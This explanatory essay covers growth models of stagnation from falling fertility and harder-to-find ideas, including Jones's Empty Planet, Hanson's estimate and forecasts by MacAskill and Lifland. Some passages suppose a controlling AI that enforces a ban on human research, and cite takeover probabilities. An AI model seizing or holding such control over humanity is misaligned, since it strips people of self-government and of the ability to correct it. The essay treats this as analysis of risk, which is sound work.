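# Stagnation from falling fertility and harder-to-find ideas, and how it compares with stagnation enforced by AI

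## What stagnation means and why growth depends on people

Technological stagnation is a period of several generations in which technology barely improves. People living through it would use much the same machines, medicines and methods as their grandparents, and their incomes would stay roughly level. Rich countries have little recent experience of this. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones noted in *AI and Economic Growth*, a 2025 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. At that rate, income doubles about every 35 years. Economists have not agreed how slow growth must be to count as stagnation, but at 0.1 percent a year, income would take about 700 years to double, and hardly anyone would notice progress within their lifetime.

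Some economists and philosophers think that progress could fade to this level without a disaster and without anyone choosing it. They argue that each new idea takes more research than the last, and that the population that supplies researchers will probably start to shrink. The philosopher William MacAskill observes in the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future that much of the growth literature set aside near-zero growth because it does not fit the regularities that Nicholas Kaldor described in 1957 for industrial economies.

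Stagnation differs from a recession, in which output falls for months or years but the underlying technology survives, and from the collapse of a civilization, in which people lose their industry and institutions. A stagnant world could be quite comfortable, and in the standard model incomes level off somewhat above where they are now. A small population doesn't amount to collapse either, since MacAskill roughly estimates that only about 80 million people were alive in 2500 BC. But he adds, crediting Matthew van der Merwe, that a society that has always been small may be sturdier than one made small by a catastrophe. A decline spread over centuries lies somewhere between those cases. Stagnation also differs from extinction because it leaves people who might resume progress.

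### Undirected and AI-enforced stagnation

Undirected stagnation is stagnation that nobody chose or enforces. Couples have fewer children for their own reasons, scientists find each discovery harder than the last, and progress slows as a result. Nobody stops a country or a religious movement from trying to restart it, so such a world has escape routes, meaning ways for progress to resume. In What We Owe The Future, MacAskill briefly argues that one of them would eventually open, because cultures change over many thousands of years and sooner or later one that restarts growth will emerge. The argument depends on his assumption that a stagnant world would not yet have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, because a world with AGI would not be stagnating.

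That premise fails under AI-enforced stagnation, in which a controlling AI keeps human science and technology from advancing. A controlling AI is an AI system, or group of systems, able to decide what humanity may do and to enforce the decision. It may be very advanced, and may even keep improving itself, while what humans can discover and build stays the same. The AI would have the power to stop any culture that tried to restart growth. MacAskill holds that AGI provides a way for one set of values to become permanent. He does not discuss a ban on research, but such a ban could presumably last by the same means.

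### Why income depends on the stock of ideas

Economists have treated technology as the source of lasting growth since the 1950s. In the models that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan published in 1956, income per person cannot keep rising unless technology keeps improving. "Technology" here includes machines and production methods, but also how efficiently an economy organizes its firms and markets. The usual proxy is total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of labour and capital combined. A slowdown in TFP can therefore reflect badly run markets as well as a shortage of inventions.

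Ideas differ from other goods because one person's use of an idea does not stop anyone else from using it. Economists call such goods non-rival; Jones prefers "infinitely usable". An apple or an hour of a surgeon's time is rival, because one person's use of it keeps others from using it. The design of the mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 is non-rival, so it had to be invented only once for billions of people to benefit. Jones, who credits the insight to Paul Romer, gives the example of a firm that has to buy a million computers to make a million workers more productive, whereas one new idea can make any number of workers more productive.

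*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) uses a simple model in which total output is Y = A^σ × N, where A is the stock of ideas, N is the number of people, and σ (sigma) measures how much ideas raise output. Dividing by N gives income per person, A^σ, which depends on the stock of ideas but not on the number of people. Twice as many people with the same ideas produce twice as much and are no richer each, but a larger stock of ideas raises everyone's income, however many people there are. Doubling both people and ideas therefore more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns.

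Researchers, engineers, entrepreneurs and sometimes ordinary workers find new ideas. Income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, and the growth of that stock depends on how many people are looking for them. Long-run growth in income therefore depends on population growth, a conclusion that Jones concedes is less intuitive than either of the steps leading to it. Because ideas cross borders, living standards in France or Canada depend on the number of people in all the countries that produce ideas, and perhaps eventually in the whole world. A country short of young people can admit migrants, but the world as a whole cannot.

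### The idea production function

Economists write the link between researchers and progress as an idea production function. In the form that Jones uses, it is

growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

The left side is the proportional growth of technology, for example 1 percent a year. On the right, N is the number of people searching for ideas. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra searchers add. If λ = 1, doubling the number of searchers doubles growth, and if λ is below 1, growth less than doubles because some searchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder past progress makes further proportional growth. The constant α (alpha) covers everything else that affects research productivity.

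If β were zero, the last term would disappear, and a constant number of researchers would produce constant growth forever, as in the early models of Romer and others. With β above zero, the same number of researchers produces slower and slower growth as technology advances. Take λ = 1 and β = 2, and suppose a million researchers now raise the level of technology by 1 percent a year. Once technology has doubled, A^(−β) is a quarter of its starting value, so a million researchers would produce only 0.25 percent growth a year, and it would take four million to keep growth at 1 percent. The table continues this calculation.

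| Level of technology (today = 1) | Researchers needed for 1% growth | Growth with 1 million researchers | Years for 1 million researchers to reach this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1% | 0 |
| 2 | 4 million | 0.25% | 150 |
| 4 | 16 million | 0.06% | 750 |
| 8 | 64 million | 0.02% | 3,150 |

With β at 2 and λ at 1, technology growing at a steady 1 percent a year doubles about every 70 years, and the number of researchers has to quadruple in that time, growing by 2 percent a year. In general, technology can grow steadily at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. Duplicated work raises the number of researchers needed, so if λ is 0.75 instead of 1, each doubling requires more than a sixfold increase. MacAskill's main text is based on a β of 2, but he notes that estimates from productivity data are closer to 3, which would mean eight times the research effort per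 doubling. Theories with β above zero are called semi-endogenous growth theories.

A research workforce can grow because the population grows or because a larger share of it does research. MacAskill's notes contain a back-of-the-envelope estimate that since 1800 the population able to contribute to frontier research has grown at least fifteenfold and the share of people doing research perhaps thirtyfold. These loose numbers suggest that the rising share has done at least as much as population growth to sustain progress so far. But the share would level off far below 100 percent, because people are also needed for other work, such as growing food and caring for the sick. After that, only population growth can keep N growing, unless something other than people can do the research.

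The table also shows that progress can become very slow even if the population doesn't shrink. Jones distinguishes between a small population and a shrinking one. A constant population, even a small one, keeps producing new ideas, and living standards rise without limit, but ever more slowly. When the population falls, N^λ and A^(−β) decline together, and technology approaches a ceiling that it never passes. But with β at 2, growth under a constant population would also slow, after several centuries, to a rate that most people would call stagnation.

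The equation greatly simplifies reality by treating researchers as interchangeable and representing the quality of universities, patent law and scientific culture with a single constant. Economists don't observe A directly, so they infer it from TFP or narrower measures of technical performance.

### Fertility, replacement and momentum

Whether N keeps growing depends in the long run on births. The standard measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her fertile years and had children at today's birth rate for each age. Calculating it for 2020 means assuming that a woman who was 20 that year will, when she turns 30, have children at the rate of women who were 30 in 2020. But if many women put off having children for a few years, the rate drops for a while even though they may have just as many in the end. Demographers therefore also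 count the children that each generation has had by the end of its fertile years.

Replacement level is the total fertility rate that keeps a population constant without migration. It is a little above two because some children die before they can become parents and slightly more boys than girls are born. The usual figure of 2.1 holds where child mortality is low. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put the global replacement level at about 2.20 and calculate that world fertility in 2026 was no higher than 2.19. They acknowledge that a gap this small is within the range of measurement error.

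Small differences in fertility around the replacement rate compound over generations. The economic demographer Dean Spears worked through the arithmetic in the podcast episode *How much does global population decline matter?* (Clearer Thinking, 2025). At one child per woman, which is close to China's rate, 100 adults have 50 children and 25 grandchildren. At the United States rate of 1.6, they would have about 80 children and 64 grandchildren. Spears says a society at 1.6 looks normal from the inside, and he thinks this is partly why the change drew so little notice.

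A population can keep growing for decades after fertility falls below replacement. Demographers call this population momentum. It happens because past growth leaves large young generations, which pass through parenthood and old age before the smaller generations behind them reduce the total. A hypothetical country has 100 million children, 70 million adults of parental age and 40 million older people, 210 million in all. Its fertility suddenly drops, so that each generation has only 90 children for every 100 of its members. One generation later, the 100 million children have become parents and had 90 million children, and the population has risen to 260 million. It reaches 271 million after another generation, then falls to about 244 million in the next.

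Real populations behave the same way. The Population Reference Bureau counts 121 countries and territories at or below replacement fertility in 2026, BAQ.KZ reported in *Әлем қартайып бара ма?* (Kazakh for "Is the world ageing?"). It projects that 58 of them will have more people in 2050 than now. The 58 include India and Mexico, where about a quarter of people are still under 15. The United Nations (2024) projected that world population would peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, some twenty years after it expects average fertility to reach two. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the peak in about 2056.

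Population momentum helps research less than these totals suggest. In the imaginary country, most working scientists would come from the parental-age group, which peaks, at 100 million, one generation before the total population does. The research-age population can therefore start to fall while the total is still growing.

### Four views of what follows

People have drawn four quite different conclusions from these same premises. Jones's 2022 paper sets out the bleakest, that progress will stop. If fertility stays below replacement everywhere and nothing takes the place of the missing researchers, knowledge and living standards level off while the population gradually vanishes. Jones calls this result the Empty Planet.

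Others think stagnation is unlikely or expect it to be brief. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a growth model in which productivity and output can outpace a declining population if research is effective enough. How reassuring this is depends on whether real research is that effective. MacAskill thinks some culture will eventually restart growth, although this could take thousands of years.

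A third view is that AI will prevent the stagnation. The N in the idea production function stands for whoever searches for ideas, and they need not be human. In his 2025 talk, Jones said that billions of virtual research assistants might one day do the searching, in which case the birth rate would lose most of its effect on progress. He also described a more modest outcome, in which AI is the latest big idea after electricity and the computer, and keeps growth at 2 percent for another 50 years when it would otherwise have slowed. That would only postpone the problem. Jones leans towards the larger effect, over about 25 years, though he admits this goes against his professional bias.

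The remaining view is that AI will help cause stagnation, by weakening research or lowering births. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models how researchers combine existing ideas into new ones. In its simulations, automation at first leads researchers to try combining more distant ideas. Past a high level of automation, they return to exploiting closely related ideas, and further use of AI eventually slows the growth of knowledge. The turning point depends on the functional forms chosen for the simulation, so the result shows that this slowdown could happen, but not when or how likely it is. It is less clear whether AI would raise or lower births. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models households that choose how many children to have and spend time raising them, in an economy where technological progress raises wages. Higher wages make children easier to afford, but they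 also increase the income parents give up for each hour spent on childcare.

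## The case that progress stops when population falls

Jones gets the Empty Planet result by adding one assumption to the idea production function, that the population shrinks by the same percentage every year. Jones writes this as N = N₀ × e^(−ηt), where N₀ is today's population, t is the number of years from now and η (eta) is the rate of decline. If η is 1 percent, the population halves about every 69 years, and after a century it falls to 37 percent of its present size. The model has no separate research profession. Everyone works, and some people have ideas while working. In a 2020 version of the paper, Jones noted that a fixed division between workers and researchers gives identical results.

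### Why technology approaches a ceiling

Suppose for now that ideas do not get harder to find (β = 0) and that researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1). Technology's growth rate is then proportional to population. If technology grows by 1 percent a year now, it will grow by half a percent a year after the population halves, and by a quarter of a percent after the population halves again. These shrinking amounts add up to a finite total, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... never exceeds 2.

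It may help to count the research itself. Call the research that today's population does in a year one unit. With the population falling by 1 percent a year, people do 0.99 units next year and about 0.98 the year after, and everyone who will ever live does about 100 units between them. People never stop having ideas, but all the research still to come amounts to a century's work at today's scale. A hundred years of growth at 1 percent multiplies technology by e, or about 2.7. With g for today's growth rate, the ceiling is

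A* = A₀ × e^(g/η)

When β is above zero, the total amount of research is still finite, but each unit raises technology by a smaller percentage than the one before. It follows from the idea production function that A^β rises in proportion to the research done. A^β therefore has a limit too, and technology approaches

A* = A₀ × (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

The parameter λ reflects that a smaller research force duplicates less work. At λ = 0.75, halving the number of researchers cuts their combined output by only about 40 percent, and all future research adds up to 133 years of work at today's scale instead of 100. Jones sets σ to 1, so income per person rises in proportion to technology and has the same ceiling.

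### How high the ceiling is

Jones starts from technology growth of 1 percent a year and takes two pairs of values for β and λ from estimates of research productivity. The table shows the results of his formulas for two rates of population decline. "Halfway" is the time until income has risen by half of its eventual total gain.

| Assumption | Final income, 1% decline | Years to halfway | Final income, 0.5% decline | Years to halfway |
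|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas do not get harder (β = 0, λ = 1) | 2.7 × today | 97 | 7.4 × today | about 250 |
| β = 2, λ = 0.75 | 1.9 × today | 73 | 2.5 × today | 133 |
| β = 3, λ = 1 | 1.6 × today | 49 | 1.9 × today | 85 |

If population falls 1 percent a year and ideas get harder to find, income ends 60 to 90 percent above today's level. Jones's text gives halfway times of 85 to 133 years for this rate of decline, and about 250 years if β = 0. But the formula in his appendix gives those times for a 0.5 percent decline, and the shorter times in the table for a 1 percent decline. The slip doesn't affect the income ceilings, but it means a 1 percent decline would bring stagnation sooner than the printed figures suggest.

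Final income depends only on the ratio of the growth rate to the rate of population decline. In the 2020 version, Jones started from 2 percent growth with a 1 percent decline and got the same final incomes, 7.4 and 1.9, that the table shows for 1 percent growth with a 0.5 percent decline. Slowing the decline raises final income much less when ideas get harder to find. Halving the decline from 1 to 0.5 percent almost triples final income if β is zero, but adds only 20 to 30 percent at the higher values of β.

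Falling population also accounts for little of the slowdown at first. With β = 3 and λ = 1, growth after a hundred years would be 0.13 percent a year if population shrank by 1 percent annually, and 0.25 percent if it stayed constant. Income would be 43 percent above today's with the shrinking population and 59 percent above it with the constant one, which makes it about 10 percent lower in the shrinking case. The gap is about the same with β = 2 and λ = 0.75. It reaches 27 to 30 percent after three centuries and keeps widening, because income has no ceiling when population is constant.

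The model treats technology as a single quantity, but real fields would probably slow at different times. Geruso and Spears, economists who study depopulation, expect slower improvement in some areas and stalled progress in others. Jones also assumes that people never lose knowledge. He notes that if knowledge decayed at a constant rate, living standards in a shrinking population would fall instead of levelling off.

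### Why delay could make stagnation permanent

These calculations take the rate of decline as given. Jones also models the case where people choose how many children to have. They divide their time between producing goods and raising children, and they value both their own consumption and the number of their descendants. Because they ignore the chance that their children will have ideas that benefit others, they have fewer children than would be best for everyone. If they care little enough about having descendants, the population shrinks.

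Jones compares the parents' choice with that of a hypothetical planner who maximizes the welfare of a typical family line and, unlike the parents, counts the value of children's ideas. In his calibration, people live for 90 years and spend an eighth of their time on children, and without a planner the population falls by 0.5 percent a year. The planner can end up in either of two stable outcomes. In the one Jones calls the Expanding Cosmos, population grows by 1.16 percent a year and income per person by 0.43 percent, forever. In the other, the Empty Planet, the planner chooses the same falling population as the parents do.

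The planner's outcome depends on the ratio A^β/N^λ, which Jones loosely calls knowledge per person. The ratio rises when technology improves and when population falls. It equals one divided by the growth rate of technology, so it is 100 when technology grows by 1 percent a year and 400 when it grows by 0.25 percent. If the planner takes over while the ratio is below about 1,020, the economy moves to the Expanding Cosmos. If the planner takes over later, when technology is growing by less than about 0.1 percent a year, even the best policy ends in the Empty Planet.

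An extra child benefits other people through new ideas, but when knowledge per person is very high, more people would add only a tiny percentage to the stock of knowledge. The planner then values children for little more than the parents' own reasons, which already lead to too few births to replace the population. As the population falls, growth slows further and the planner values extra children even less. By the time the planner prefers a shrinking population, when the ratio of knowledge to people is about 1,600, income can rise only another 31 percent.

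If growth starts at 1 percent and the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, the point of no return under Jones's equations is about 240 years away. By then, population would be 30 percent of today's and income about twice as high.

"Trapped" also has a narrow meaning here. After the deadline, the planner judges that the gain in ideas no longer justifies the output lost to raising more children. People could still have more children, and a society that wanted more people or more knowledge for other reasons could decide to. The loss of output is large even before the deadline. People in the Expanding Cosmos spend 46 percent of their time on children, which at any given level of technology leaves them with 38 percent less output per person than if they spent an eighth.

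Whether a good outcome exists also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. Jones's main case uses a conventional middle value for this rate. In his appendix, he finds that if the loss is somewhat faster and ideas are just as important, the Empty Planet is the only steady state, so there is no good outcome to miss. The case for a point of no return depends on this rate, so it is weaker than the case for a ceiling, which needs only a population that keeps shrinking.

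### Hanson's shortcut

The economist Robin Hanson estimates the remaining progress more simply in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy. Total future innovation then depends on total future output, which is finite if the economy shrinks forever. He asks how long an economy that kept growing would take to produce the same total. If the growing economy doubles every D years and the shrinking one halves every H years, the answer is

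T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

World output has doubled about every 24 years since 1980, so Hanson sets D at 23.9 years. He expects growth to turn to decline in about 30 years, and assumes the economy then shrinks as fast as the population. His three values for H correspond to different fertility rates.

| Children per woman | Halving time (H) | T | Total, with 30 years before the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
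| 1.05 | 30 years | 28 years | 58 years' worth |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 43 years | 73 years' worth |
| 1.68 | 120 years | 62 years | 92 years' worth |

Hanson concludes that the world can expect roughly as much further innovation as a growing world would produce in 60 to 90 years. It would take much longer to arrive, since most of the later innovation would come from a shrinking economy. He thinks this estimate is a little high, because a real economy would slow gradually before it began to shrink.

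Hanson's result closely matches Jones's but doesn't independently support it, because when Jones's ceiling is converted into years of growth at today's rate, his formula turns into Hanson's. D becomes the time in which research effort must double to keep progress steady, and H the time in which it halves. With β = 3, λ = 1 and 1 percent annual growth, D is 23 years, almost the same as Hanson's figure. If population falls by 1 percent a year, 46 years' worth of progress remain at the start of the decline by Jones's formula, and 47 by Hanson's. Both calculations would be wrong if steady progress did not require growing research effort.

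One reader of Hanson's post objected that innovation should be measured per year of human life lived, arguing that nobody would be worse off if everything in the universe ran at half speed. This objection is about how much a slowdown matters, not whether it would happen. Another reader thought that innovation had caused population growth more than the reverse, and that with much better institutions a population a tenth the size could innovate more than today's. Hanson partly anticipates this in the post, where he writes that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation without much success. Even if they succeeded, a single improvement in institutions would raise the limit on progress without removing it.

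### A larger share of people in research

A shrinking population could keep up its research for a while by having a larger share of its people do it. In *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely* (2024), Weil objects that Jones makes population the only means of speeding up technology. Having more children is a roundabout way to get more scientists, Weil argues, and changing education policy is easier. Axios' *How economic growth can endure as population growth slows* (2021), a report on a related paper by Jones, also points to education and wider opportunity as ways to keep new ideas coming.

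In Jones's formula, progress would still stop even if the share of people doing research rose tenfold just as the population began to fall by 1 percent a year. Final income would be 3.1–4.0 times today's level, compared with 1.6–1.9 times without the increase in researchers.

If spread out to keep the number of researchers constant, the tenfold increase would offset a 1 percent annual population decline for about 230 years. Growth would still slow during that time if ideas get harder to find. To hold growth at 1 percent a year, research effort would have to rise by about 3 percent a year while the population fell by 1 percent, which would use up the tenfold increase in about 60 years.

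Education could also make each researcher better. Jones finds that rising quality could make up for falling numbers indefinitely only if each generation gained proportionally as much from its years at school as the last, even though children start from the same point every time. He finds no evidence of such ever-rising returns, and thinks it more natural that sixteen years of schooling brings each generation to a similar high level. He also notes that if city dwellers produce more ideas per person than others, continued urbanization could delay the Empty Planet, though the effect would end once nearly everyone lived in a city.

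### Researchers from poorer countries

Much of the world's population still lives far from the places where people do frontier research. Weil expects the worldwide number of researchers to keep growing for several decades, even as the workforces of many rich countries shrink, because more countries are reaching the technological frontier and education is improving in very populous ones such as China and India. He cites a 2018 projection by the Wittgenstein Centre, a demographic research institute in Vienna. In that projection, world population starts to fall in 2075, but the number of people with secondary education is still growing in 2100, when the projection ends.

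Because ideas cross borders, a country's technology can keep advancing even if its own population shrinks. Weil mentions one possible exception, from earlier work with Jillian Berk. Slower population growth makes a country's workforce older, so its workers learned their skills longer ago, from teachers who had also trained long before.

The offset will probably last for most of this century, and perhaps longer, because someone who finishes secondary school in 2100 could work until about 2150. But the projection counts potential researchers, who need universities, laboratories and employers willing to hire them before they can do research. If fertility falls faster than the 2018 projection assumed, the number of educated people will peak sooner.

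The gain can happen only once, because after every country has joined the frontier and educated its young people, the worldwide pool shrinks along with the population. Each doubling of the pool offsets about 69 years of a 1 percent annual decline if the aim is to keep the number of researchers constant, but fewer than 20 years if the aim is steady growth. Even two doublings, a fourfold expansion, would keep growth at its present rate for less than 40 years.

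### More capital and resources per person

A shrinking population keeps the buildings, machines and roads of a larger one, so each person has more capital to work with. Sasaki and Hoshida (2017), in *The Effects of Negative Population Growth*, argue that this could keep incomes rising after technological progress stops. In their semi-endogenous model, output per person keeps growing even though the share of workers in research falls to zero within a finite time and technological progress fades away.

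Jones replies that Sasaki and Hoshida assume capital never wears out. If it wears out, capital per person can rise forever only when the population shrinks faster than capital wears out. He puts plausible population decline at 1 percent a year or less, and the rate at which capital wears out at 3 to 5 percent or more. At those rates, capital per person settles at a constant level once technology stops improving.

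That level may still be higher than today's. In a standard Solow model with no technological progress, income per person eventually rises by about 22 percent if population growth falls from 1 percent a year to minus 1 percent. Half of the gain comes within 26 years and more than nine-tenths within a century. These figures assume that people save a constant share of income, capital loses 5 percent of its value a year and a third of income goes to the owners of capital.

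Land and minerals do not wear out the way machines do. Sasaki and Mino (2021), in *Effects of Exhaustible Resources and Declining Population on Economic Growth*, find that output per person can keep growing in the long run whether the population rises or falls. Jones doubts that abundant resources could have this effect. He asks whether a lone Robinson Crusoe with all the earth's land and minerals would have an extremely high income. If capital and resources are poor substitutes for labour, even unlimited amounts per person would produce a limited income. The economist Kevin Kuruc, in Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Demographic Headwinds* (2026), adds that natural resources now constrain rich economies only weakly, so more of them per person would make little difference to living standards.

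Weil's estimates are the best guide to how much the economic effects of low fertility offset one another over the next few generations. A smaller new generation needs less new capital, and families spend less on raising children, but each worker eventually has more old people to support. Using South Korean death rates and leaving technology aside, Weil compares a constant population with one that has long been shrinking by 2 percent a year. Consumption per person is 7.5 percent lower in the shrinking population, or 14.5 percent lower if he allows for the greater needs of old people.

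*How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?* (Weil 2026) includes technological progress and concludes that low fertility would probably lower US living standards, but only slightly and after a long adjustment. A return to replacement fertility would lower living standards for several decades, because families would have more children to support before any of them started work.

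This can be reconciled with Jones. In Jones's equation, a 1 percent population decline lowers income by about 10 percent after a century. Weil points out that ordinary market discount rates make events a century away count for little, so an economist who uses those rates can reasonably call that loss small. The argument about stagnation concerns the centuries after that, when the extra capital has had its full effect and the loss is still growing.

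### Models in which research outruns the decline

Jones presents the Empty Planet as a neglected possibility and says his results are not a forecast. Artificial intelligence might do the research, people might stop dying of old age, or groups with high fertility might come to dominate the population. Some economists have also built models in which progress can continue while the population falls, even without such changes.

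*Wealth Creation, Wealth Dilution and Demography* (2020) presents a model in which productivity and fertility affect each other, and the population stabilizes because wealth is spread over more people. That would remove Jones's ceiling, but only if real birth rates respond to wealth in this way. Weil sees nothing in modern rich countries that would return fertility to replacement level.

*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* presents a model in which technology can keep growing even as the population shrinks. New ideas in this model depend on research spending as well as on the number of researchers. Better technology raises output, part of the extra output pays for more research, and the research improves technology again. Growth can continue this way if the loop is strong enough.

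The required strength looks implausible given the estimates of β that Jones uses. In the common version of the model where technology makes each worker more productive, 1 percent more research spending has to produce more than β percent more new ideas. Doubling research spending alone would then have to produce more than four times as many new ideas if β is 2, and more than eight times as many if β is 3. Economists usually assume that it produces at most twice as many.

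Even if the loop were that strong, the path would be fragile, because small departures from it grow in the model. An economy slightly below the path would fall further behind, since weaker technology would support less research, and one slightly above it would grow faster and faster. When the loop is weaker and the population is shrinking, technology declines along the model's only steady path, because old knowledge goes out of use faster than the remaining researchers can replace it.

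## Estimates of how likely and how lasting stagnation would be

Published estimates of the chance that the world stagnates this century run from 1 to 35 percent. The highest is MacAskill's, in the notes to What We Owe The Future, where he considers four paths the world could take up to 2100. He gave a 35 percent chance that growth slows and tends towards stagnation, and a 30 percent chance that it speeds up, perhaps because of AI. He gave a 25 percent chance that world GDP keeps growing by 2 to 4 percent a year, as it has for the last hundred years, and a 10 percent chance that a catastrophe kills billions of people. He added that these figures were extraordinarily uncertain, and that he would probably disagree with some of them by the time the book came out.

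The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks 35 percent is far too high. In *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), he put the chance at 5 percent. Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety, including Lifland, also reached a combined forecast of 5 percent, with a range of 1 to 10 percent. Because his forecast was part of the combined figure, that figure is only partly independent of his.

Robin Hanson treats stagnation as the most likely future, though he gives no percentage. In his blog post *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he writes that he used to expect rapid growth but now expects economic decline and a pause in innovation, starting in about 40 years and lasting several centuries. He sees only an "off chance" that human-level AI or much longer lifespans will come first, or that elites will fix low fertility.

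| Author | Chance this century | What counts as stagnation | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | 35% | World GDP growth slows and tends towards stagnation, without a major catastrophe | Over 1,000 years on average, in an example |
| Lifland | 5% | Same as MacAskill | 600 years on average |
| Five Samotsvety forecasters | 5% (range 1–10%) | Same as MacAskill | No estimate |
| Hanson | Expected, no figure | The economy shrinks and innovation nearly stops | Several centuries |

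### How the definition changes the answer

GDP growth is an imprecise measure of technological stagnation because it also depends on population. If technology improves by 1 percent a year while the population shrinks by 1 percent, world output stays flat even though income per person keeps rising.

The table uses Jones's equation to show how much the choice of test matters. It assumes that technology grows by 1 percent a year until the population suddenly starts to fall by 1 percent a year. The ranges come from the two pairs of values for β and λ used earlier (β = 3 with λ = 1, and β = 2 with λ = 0.75).

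| Test for stagnation | Years after the decline begins |
|---|---|
| World output stops growing | 0 |
| Technology grows by less than 0.5% a year | 22–32 |
| Technology grows by less than 0.1% a year | 118–165 |

If world population began falling by 1 percent a year in about 2056, when Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect it to peak, technology would grow by more than 0.1 percent a year until at least the 2170s. If the decline began in the mid-2080s, when the United Nations expects the peak, growth would stay above 0.5 percent until after 2100. Growth could start to fade before the peak, because the research-age population shrinks first. Even so, MacAskill's 35 percent makes most sense as the chance that growth will be clearly declining by 2100. The chance that progress will have almost stopped by then must be much lower, unless something other than falling population and harder-to-find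 ideas slows it.

### Why MacAskill and Lifland disagree

Most of the gap between 35 and 5 percent comes from different expectations about AI. Lifland assumes that a world with transformative AI would not stagnate, much as MacAskill does for AGI. Lifland infers that MacAskill gives transformative AI a 33 percent chance by 2100, adding MacAskill's 30 percent for faster growth to his 3 percent for a takeover by AI whose goals conflict with human preferences. That leaves 67 percent for worlds without transformative AI, so a 35 percent chance of stagnation overall implies a 52 percent chance in those worlds (35/67).

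Lifland puts the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80 percent, provided no catastrophe comes first. That leaves 20 percent for worlds without it, and his 5 percent for stagnation is a quarter of that. If he shared MacAskill's expectations about AI but kept his own view of worlds without it, his estimate for stagnation would be about 17 percent. MacAskill's estimate would fall from 35 to about 10 percent if he adopted Lifland's 80 percent and changed nothing else.

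The 52 percent is uncertain because MacAskill never gave a separate figure for transformative AI in his four paths. Elsewhere in the notes he calls it plausible that AGI will come soon, with perhaps a 50 percent chance by 2050. If his chance of transformative AI by 2100 were also 50 percent, stagnation would have to happen in 70 percent of the remaining worlds to reach 35 percent overall. The 67 percent also includes worlds that suffer a catastrophe. Without those worlds, MacAskill's odds of stagnation against continued growth are 35 to 25, or about 58 percent for stagnation.

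Lifland has two main reasons for thinking that growth without AI would hold up better than MacAskill expects. He expects that some countries would try human cloning or genetic enhancement if stagnation looked likely. He also doubts that research productivity has fallen as far as MacAskill thinks. Both accept that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800. Measured productivity growth has stayed roughly level, so MacAskill concludes that research productivity has fallen at least 500-fold. Lifland suspects that the statistics miss much of the value of software and the internet, and that real progress could be 5 to 50 times faster than in 1800. If so, research productivity has fallen only 10- to 100-fold.

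MacAskill considers this kind of objection in his notes and argues that the statistics before 1970 missed even more, such as the benefits of the telephone, electric light and running water. Lifland is unconvinced, but he moved closer to MacAskill's view while writing the review. In earlier drafts he thought research productivity might not have fallen at all, and he put the chance of stagnation at a tenth of MacAskill's figure, which he later raised to a seventh.

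Growth could also continue for some time because population growth has recently contributed little to it. US income per person has grown roughly 2 percent a year over the past 60 years. Jones attributes only about 0.3 percentage points of that to population growth, and about 0.7 points to a rising share of people in research. That share is still small enough to keep rising for decades, which supports a lower estimate of the chance of stagnation this century but is weaker evidence about later centuries.

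### Repeating the sum with other forecasts of AI

The same calculation works with other AI forecasts. In a later addition to his review, Lifland reports that the Samotsvety forecasters put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 81 percent if no catastrophe comes first, which is almost exactly his own estimate.

The table below multiplies the chance that such AI does not arrive by the chance of stagnation without it. No one has endorsed the results as forecasts. The 20 percent in the top row is the central estimate from a study by Davidson that MacAskill cites. The 90 percent is the top of a range that MacAskill quotes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI timelines. Lifland regards 50 percent as a cautious lower bound.

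| Chance of such AI by 2100 | Stagnation, if 52% likely without AI | Stagnation, if 25% likely without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Davidson) | 42% | 20% |
| 33% (MacAskill, as Lifland reads him) | 35% | 17% |
| 50% (Lifland's lower bound) | 26% | 13% |
| 80% (Lifland, and roughly Samotsvety) | 10% | 5% |
| 90% (top of Cotra's range) | 5% | 3% |

With an 80 percent chance of such AI, the estimates are 10 and 5 percent, much closer together than the original 35 and 5. MacAskill might not accept 10 percent as his current view, but his focus has changed. Rob Wiblin interviewed him again for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours a few years after the book, and introduced him as having reoriented his work towards AGI.

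The table assumes that AI of this kind rules out stagnation. Stagnation might instead have a 10 percent chance even with such AI, perhaps because the AI was too expensive to use widely in research or because a government restricted it. With an 80 percent chance of AI, that would add 8 percentage points to both results, raising them to about 18 and 13 percent. The assumption would then matter more than the remaining disagreement between MacAskill and Lifland.

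The sum also treats the arrival of AI as independent of stagnation, although slower research could delay AI. In his post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a race to develop cheap human-level AI before the economy declines too far. He thinks this will be hard and that policies to slow AI would make it harder.

Earlier AI would make undirected stagnation less likely, but it could also bring a controlling AI sooner. MacAskill put stagnation at 35 percent and an AI takeover this century at about 3 percent, making stagnation about twelve times as likely. Lifland put stagnation at 5 percent and a takeover at 35 percent, making a takeover seven times as likely. The Samotsvety forecasters put a takeover at 25 percent by 2100.

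None of these takeover figures is an estimate of AI-enforced stagnation. Lifland thinks the great majority of takeovers would kill everyone or be practically as bad, and he does not say how often people would survive under a ban on progress. An AI could also become a controlling AI without seizing power, because people could hand power to it.

### How long stagnation would last

MacAskill's figure for duration comes from an example in the book, which Lifland quotes. Even someone who gives a 90 percent chance to a couple of centuries of stagnation, and only 10 percent to ten thousand years, should expect it to last more than a thousand years on average. With "a couple of centuries" taken as 200 years, the average is

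0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years

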